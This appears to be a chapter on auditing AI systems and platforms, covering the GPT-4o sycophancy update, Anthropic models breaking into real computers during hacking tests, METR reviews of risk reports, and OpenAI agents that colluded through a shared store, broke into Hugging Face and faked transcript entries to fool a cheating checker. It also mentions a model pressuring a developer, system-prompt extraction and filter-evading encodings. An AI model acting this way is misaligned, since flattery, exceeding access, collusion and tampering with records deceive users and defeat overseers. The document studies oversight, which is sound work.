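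The Act addresses that kind of harm through another duty, which requires platforms to assess the risks their services create. That duty is much harder to audit, because the auditor has to judge whether the company looked for the right risks and investigated them properly. A thorough-looking document may be wrong, as Equifax's tidy risk registers were. The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request, so regulators can later check both the assessment and the auditor's opinion of it.

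An audit's findings can also depend on how the auditor chooses the sample. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) discusses this problem and how to judge whether content is illegal. Suppose a platform says that it removes illegal posts reliably. If the auditor checks 1,000 posts that the platform removed and finds that 990 were illegal, few of the platform's removals are mistakes. But this sample doesn't include any illegal posts that the platform left online. To estimate how many there are, the auditor needs a random sample of the posts that are still up, and someone qualified to judge them under each country's law. Illegal posts may be so rare that even a large random sample contains only a few.

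### The faults that nobody found

Except in the experiments with planted faults, nobody can count the faults that auditors missed. *Gender Shades* showed that outsiders can find a serious fault in commercial software, but we can't calculate from it what share of serious faults outsiders find. Audits that find nothing also attract less attention, so the famous examples probably make outside audits look more successful than they are.

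These studies provide equally limited evidence about effects. New York did not choose at random which employers had to comply, and nobody has reliable figures on discrimination before and after the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to observe. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

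A second auditor can help estimate how many faults the first one missed. Suppose one auditor finds 10 faults in a product and another, working separately, finds 8, of which 4 are the same. The second auditor therefore found 40% of the first one's faults. If its 8 faults are also 40% of all the faults, there must be about 20 in total. The two auditors found 14 between them, so about 6 remain undiscovered.

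This estimate is usually too low, because both auditors find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. It also omits faults that neither auditor would recognise as faults. Local Law 144, for example, requires auditors to calculate impact ratios for race and sex, but not to consider age or disability. In 2023, the company iTutorGroup settled a federal claim that its software had automatically rejected older applicants, which Wright and colleagues describe as the first US case of bias in algorithmic hiring. If the software rejected older people of every race and sex at the same rate, an audit under New York's law would have given it perfect ratios.

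## Case reports from inside AI developers

Audits of products in use can find faults but rarely show how they got past the people who built the product. Some AI developers have described this themselves, and a few have let outsiders read their records and question their staff. These case reports can prove that a kind of failure happens and sometimes explain why, but they can't show how often it happens, because the developer decides which mistakes to describe and which outsiders to let in.

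### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

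OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, a model answers many questions, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it follows the company's rules. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably weakened the one that had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

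The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared test questions | Mathematics, programming, conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Whether the answers felt helpful and fitted the company's rules | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers about suicide or health | Did not stop the release |
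| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The testers' warning was vague. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not turned this work into a test that a model had to pass before release. It had to choose between good figures and a few people's impressions, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

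The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured users' approval, which training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people too much would do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also has a section on avoiding sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). An internal auditor who compared the Model Spec with the list of release tests would have seen that no test covered this rule. The auditor would have needed only the two documents and the authority to ask why they didn't match, not access to the model's weights. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have acted on the finding, since it had already heard the testers' doubts and gone ahead with the release.

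Outsiders had less evidence when they tried to explain the flattery. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its standing instructions and compared them with those in use after the withdrawal. He found changes that could have caused the problem. But OpenAI had altered the instructions on the Sunday evening as an emergency repair, so some of the changes may have been part of the fix. Only OpenAI could examine the training signals that it considers the likely cause.

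OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when the metrics looked good, test for sycophancy before release, and try some models on volunteers first. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done this time because it expected the change to be subtle. The account is believable because so much of it embarrasses the company. But OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts or who overruled them, and no outsider checked the account.

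### Break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records

Companies also find serious faults before anyone else does. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the tests, which an outside firm had built, connected to the internet.

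*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic wanted to disclose them quickly, so it used an AI agent for the search, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering records to share with METR for an outside review. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

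Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan selected. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

No outsider could have done such a large search alone, but the four known incidents are a poor measure of how many others it would miss. By the formula for clean tests, a search that finds all four could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents. Even that limit is too low, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like. The first scan also ruled out about 98% of the transcripts, so the search would have missed any incident that left no obvious trace of internet access.

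A company that finds a fault is not necessarily a neutral judge of what the fault means. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence that the models had the wrong goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to a critic's list summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

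Some failures are almost invisible from outside the company. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's own risk report, that these filters did not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A tester using the public product would presumably have found the filters working throughout those eleven months. The disclosure is a point in favour of internal checks, although a good check would have found the problem sooner.

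### Quick tests, rival developers and government institutes

The shallowest outside reviews are short tests before a release. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a preliminary evaluation through the API, with a little extra information from the company. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and completed some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't carry out research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably on its own, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it.

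METR published that result on June 9, 2026. The next month, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum, the institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they had tested. METR's evaluation measured what the model could do, not how it would behave, so this behavior doesn't mean the evaluation failed. But anyone who took an outside expert test as a general assurance would have been wrong.

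In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual filters relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude. It also found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except o3. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept its errors down but made it less useful.

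A rival developer has the skill to test a model and no wish to flatter its maker, but it may go easy because its own models are about to be tested in return. The two companies had developed their tests mainly on their own models, so a low score for the other's model could partly reflect an unfamiliar format. Neither company examined how the other made decisions, so the exchange could reveal sycophancy in GPT-4o but not that testers had been overruled.

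Government institutes have had more access, and developers have credited them with specific repairs. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the British and American institutes tested prototypes of its filters before release, along with versions of the model that had fewer protections. They found a way to encode harmful conversations that hid a wide range of requests from the filters. Anthropic said it then redesigned the filters to deal with the whole class of attack rather than a single example.

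OpenAI gave a similar account that month. The British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to fixes. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The centre found two security holes that OpenAI's other protections seemed to make harmless, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI closed the holes within one business day.

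These are the clearest cases of outsiders making an AI product safer. They resemble the penetration tests that companies buy for themselves, in that the developer wanted to know about the vulnerabilities and could fix them without giving up a product. They are weaker evidence about what happens when an institute finds a problem that would be expensive to fix. They also come from the companies' own announcements, which would be unlikely to include a finding that nobody acted on.

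### Reading the developer's argument

Other outsiders have examined a developer's argument instead of its model. Anthropic publishes risk reports that present its evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, usually after seeing nonpublic material.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supported the company's view that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, with one main disagreement. METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The section relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, and in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that it did not adequately support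 its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated them. The outside review gave readers a better argument but did not change the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered models up to July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Much of it concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to its contents list, the report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities the company hasn't noticed, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It also argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model in most situations without anyone noticing, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low. If one of these claims is wrong, the report argues, monitoring and other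 safeguards will probably still prevent a catastrophe. The company rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk.

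It is possible to agree with the conclusion and reject much of the argument. An engineer might judge a car with untested brakes safe because its top speed is 10 kilometres an hour. The verdict is right, but it can't be relied on once someone fits a stronger engine. If METR's reasoning is correct, the low risk in August depended on a fact about the models that their developer is working to change.

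The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have learned this from the public version alone. They still can't judge the examples for themselves, but they know to lower their estimate of the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge that their review was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could spot a weak inference but not a false measurement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had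 not.

Anthropic also included a review by Claude itself in the report. A model may well notice gaps in an argument, but if it were misaligned, its opinion that it wasn't would be very weak evidence.

### Access to the models that only employees use

Four developers gave METR access to their internal models, as well as documents, for its pilot risk report of early 2026. METR studied the models' abilities and alignment, and how the companies used and monitored them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

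METR was judging what could happen and did not report finding such a group. Still, a single developer would have had little reason to publish that judgement about itself. Covering four companies at once also made it harder for readers to blame the problem on one firm's carelessness. In October 2026, METR reported that a trial of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents had revealed several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

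### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Many of the exercises could not be solved by the permitted method. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated began exchanging messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

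OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on August 26, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions.

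1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend any of them for the public?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they write down, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the exercises themselves contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble a list METR had proposed earlier for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh. That question was fair, but its answer could make the company look better. The investigators did find that the impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's designers put at 30% to 40% of the total, pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

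The agreement limited the investigation to the agents. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intruders got, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the company's planned repairs would work, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13, when the period under investigation ended. An audit of OpenAI would have had to cover all of this.

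### How the investigators checked their evidence

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators worked there from July 29 to 31 and wrote a first report, which raised questions about the data. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The extra visits changed the result. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how the intruders worked, but not what the other agents on the message board were doing. For the third visit, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators had also taken "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was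 the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.

The auditors tested whether the new collection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the auditors could read only a little over 90% of the activity. Other auditors could use this method with little effort wherever a company keeps two separate records of the same events, because they can find gaps in each record by comparing it with the other.

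They could not check everything in this way. The table shows what some important points rest on.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The transcripts cover most of the activity on the board | The investigators traced a random sample of messages |
| Another 18.8 million entries in the software store were not messages | They examined these together with an OpenAI researcher |
| The main board held at least 95% of the agents' messages in the store | OpenAI's estimate, which fitted what the investigators knew but which they did not check carefully |
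| OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts | OpenAI's assurance, and no sign to the contrary |
| OpenAI did not intend to release the main model | OpenAI's statement |
| No agent succeeded in deleting records of its past actions | The investigators looked for cases and found none, but could not rule them out |

The biggest gap was that the investigators could not query the internal model that about 95% of the agents involved ran on. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written at the time, but they could not put the model back in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again, or change one detail to test an explanation of what had set it off.

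### What the investigation added, and the objections to it

OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the outside investigators' work, so the two accounts don't count as separate confirmation. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. They added their own account of the agents' behaviour, which they built from the raw records.

Their most useful finding for auditors is that some agents faked entries in their own transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the collection showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They wrongly assumed that a program would read the transcripts to check whether they had cheated. In the cases that the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling this program, not people. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain fakes. In one, a command that should have printed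 "REAL" is followed by the result "SPOOFTEST".

All the fakes the investigators noticed were small, obvious trials. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but skilful fakes are hard to find. Financial auditors have long known that a client may alter the books, and here the system being audited had worked on altering the evidence. That is a reason to store such records where no agent can reach them.

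The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% of the agents involved. It produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but nobody could have read so much in six days.

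OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state that, apart from cuts they mention in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR needs good relations with developers, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

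Critics had already questioned how far METR can act as a check on the companies it depends on for access. Gyges, writing in September about METR's planned role at Anthropic, objects that it has too few staff and too little independence. Amodei had compared evaluators working inside an AI company to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Gyges replies that METR has nothing like a regulator's authority. The investigation also drew attention to the family tie described earlier.

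The objection about staff has some force here. Three people working eight hours a day for six days put in 144 hours, while the blue team in the sandbagging game had 240 hours for five prepared models and still misjudged three of them. The objection about authority applies mainly to the excluded questions. Nothing in the findings suggests that the three were lenient with the agents, but a body with legal powers could have insisted on examining OpenAI's safeguards as well.

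### Employee-level access at Anthropic

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the employee-like access Anthropic announced in October 2026 covers six METR staff, who also received company hardware and a place to work. On November 5, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw extensive private data for the study. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each new model and build safeguards for it.

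METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the acceleration might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

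Nobody outside the company could have discovered this difference by testing a model, because it concerns how certain Anthropic was, and only someone who had read both versions could compare them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not. It also warns that much of the missing material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

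## Surveys of published reports: what is disclosed and what is acted on

Few people will ever have the inside access to an AI developer that METR has had. Everyone else depends on published documents: developers' reports on their own tests, their safety policies, and the findings that outsiders manage to publish. Several groups of researchers have systematically reviewed these documents and recorded what they contain, what they omit, and how companies responded to unfavorable findings.

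### What developers disclose about their own tests

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a model report, also called a system card, with the results of its safety tests. In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 of these reports to the organisations that carried them out. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers carried out 68% themselves, so readers rely mostly on developers' descriptions of their own work. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' reports, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

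In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how completely the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro described those evaluations. They compared the reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM has 28 criteria covering what an outside expert would need to know to judge such a test, including the number of questions, how the developer graded the answers, which safeguards were switched on and how well human experts did. No more than 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

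For most tests, two of the researchers separately marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met. All three then discussed the disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. McCaslin had led the work on STREAM. STREAM came out after the three model reports, so the comparison doesn't show that any company broke a promise.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully, but no company met them consistently. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave margins of error without scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores without margins of error.

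These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.)

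The question format OpenAI used for the virology test probably hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer to each question, and reported a score of 59% for both. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later used a harder format that asked them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, but a reader without SecureBio's expertise could not have known that the format mattered.

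Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required textbook facts or the kind of planning an attacker would need.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, so a low score might mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testers hadn't tried hard enough. No company specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. For example, a developer might conclude that the risk is acceptable after its model answers 40% of the questions about dangerous pathogens correctly. If the developer never set a limit, it could have drawn the same conclusion from 60%, and an auditor has nothing to compare the score with.

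Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a weapons test could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues counted a detail as disclosed if the company withheld it for security reasons and a third party vouched for it. They also chose three of the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, or too little about these tests to compare. The results therefore probably make the industry look better than it was in spring 2025. They don't cover red teaming or experiments with human volunteers, and later reports may be better.

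### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A model report describes past tests, while a safety framework describes what the company will do about future results, such as which safeguards it will add if a model becomes able to help with a cyberattack. An auditor checking whether a developer keeps its promises would start with the framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to those they considered more important. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it was exemplary.

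Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The table shows the median for each part of the frameworks, and the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best passage on each criterion from any of the 12.

| Part of the framework | What it should explain | Median | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which risks the company looks for, including new ones | 16% | 47% |
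| Analysis | How much risk it accepts and how it measures this | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | Which safeguards it will use and how it checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, so most companies could improve a lot by copying commitments that a competitor has made. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%.

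The percentages measure what companies promised in their frameworks, not how safe the companies are, and Stelling and colleagues deliberately set the standard well above current practice. A company with good safety practices could score badly if its framework lacked detail, and a company could score well without following its framework. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model report. The scores also depend heavily on wording. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its commitments were more explicit, although another ranking that looked beyond the frameworks gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

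Many of the low scores are due to vague language. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. They call the risk they won't accept "severe" without defining the word. Suppose Larch promises that it "may consider suspending the assistant if leaks become severe". If a hundred letters leak and Larch carries on, it has kept its promise, because it may have considered a suspension and decided that a hundred wasn't severe. An audit needs a claim that could turn out to be false. If Larch promised to suspend the assistant within a day whenever it granted more than 1% of improper requests in a monthly sample of 3,000, the auditor could check the samples and the dates.

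Several companies also judge risk partly by what competitors are doing. If a rival lowered its standards first, an auditor could find that a company had complied with its framework while taking more risk than the year before.

A company can also rewrite the framework. xAI's draft contained specific limits on what a model could do. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests in July 2025, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained those limits. There may have been a good reason, since a limit chosen early can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But unless a company publishes its reasons for each change, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a flawed limit or weakened its commitments. Uncertainty about future models is a fair argument for revising commitments often, but a weak argument for writing them so that they can't be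 broken.

Anthropic has since replaced the version that came first in this ranking, and other companies have updated theirs. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but said they had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical limits, clear authority over decisions and truly independent audits.

Better drafting may not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing safety commitments is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that anyone could prove or disprove. Cotra has done this kind of work, as one of the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents. The objection applies less to questions such as whether a filter was running or whether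 a company tested the version it released.

### What happens after outsiders find a fault

It is harder to establish whether companies act on what outsiders tell them. The largest study of this so far is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard. Casper, who had earlier argued for white-box audits, published it with three colleagues in November 2026. They narrowed down the published findings in four steps.

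1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings about the most capable models.
2. They kept 211 findings that were based on tests, reflected badly on a model or developer that they could identify, and might involve a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
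3. Of these, 179 met criteria for a significant risk that the researchers had fixed in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a public response by the company. They found none that qualified for 154, or 86%.

To qualify, a response had to be a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a restriction on who could use it or a new safeguard. A promise to take a finding seriously would not count. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. Anthropic's redesign of its filters after the British and American institutes broke through them seems to fit this definition. The 154 may therefore include some findings that a company answered in public, but vaguely or with a measure the researchers considered too small.

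The study may miss faults that companies fixed without saying so. Companies can have good reasons to stay quiet, since describing a repair may help attackers work out what to try next, and lawyers may worry that it admits liability. A company may also have already known about the fault, or fixed it as a side effect of training the next model, leaving no separate repair to announce. A company that reduced its errors as much as Face++ did after *Gender Shades*, but didn't credit the audit, would count in this study as not having responded.

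The sample could also make companies look less responsive than they are. It includes only published findings, but evaluators who work closely with a developer may report faults privately without publishing them, and developers may fix those faults fastest. And companies had only a few months to respond to the latest findings.

Other errors would make companies look better. A developer can announce a repair that doesn't work, as Larch did when it blocked requests for a "realistic example" and left the letters in the model. If a developer kept an evaluator from publishing a finding, that finding wouldn't appear among the 1,120. Choosing the 211 also involved judgment, because the safety frameworks used as the standard are vague about which risks are serious.

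For 86% of the 179 serious findings, the public has no specific, attributable evidence that a company dealt with the fault. This does not show that 86% of the faults are still there. If the announced measures were real, companies acted on at least 25 of the findings, or 14%, and the true share could be much higher. The lack of evidence is less alarming than unfixed faults would be, but it is still bad for anyone who wants to rely on outside evaluation. A hospital choosing an assistant needs to know whether the fault in last year's report is still there, and in most cases it couldn't find out from the developer's publications.

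Repeating the original tests on the current models could settle part of the question. Outsiders found many of the faults with ordinary access, so retesting those wouldn't require the companies' permission, and 154 findings are few enough to retest. A retest would show which faults remained, but not whether the outside finding had prompted a repair. It would also have to allow for models that have learned to recognise a published test.

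Governments did little to make up for the companies' silence. By the researchers' count, policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. The researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes. A later section covers existing legal duties.

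### The dispute over who controls publication

All these surveys depend on what outsiders are allowed to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", though it also mentioned the need to protect confidential information, as Radar Digital reports.

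In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both still wanted strict control on October 5, after their public promises, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

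The companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, and that it approves reports only from new firms that are still learning how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. The account of the talks rests on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's answer confirms that it approves reports by the evaluators with the least experience of resisting pressure from a developer.

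*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) is mainly about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Most outside evaluators, it notes, have never had access to a developer's live systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether its safeguards and working practices are good enough. The paper describes embedded assessment as promising but underdeveloped, because earlier proposals to copy the on-site reviews of other industries don't specify what such reviews would involve for AI. Companies and evaluators are therefore negotiating without an established template.

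The companies plausibly fear that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal, according to Reuters, is for the developer's employees to observe the evaluators. Another would bar evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at a second. Either would reduce the risk of leaks but weaken the audit somewhat. Staff may speak less frankly with a colleague listening, and an evaluator confined to one company can't compare it with others, as METR did when it studied four developers together.

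Both companies also have commercial reasons to avoid bad news. Reuters says they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. A trade-secret rule can serve that interest even if nobody acts dishonestly, because the developer usually decides what counts as a secret.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for the work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on this client, but the unit doing the work may still want the contract renewed.

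METR has stronger terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR staff in its offices. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, so they may not be able to explain an unfavorable conclusion even though they can publish it.

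### What redaction removes and what a statement can repair

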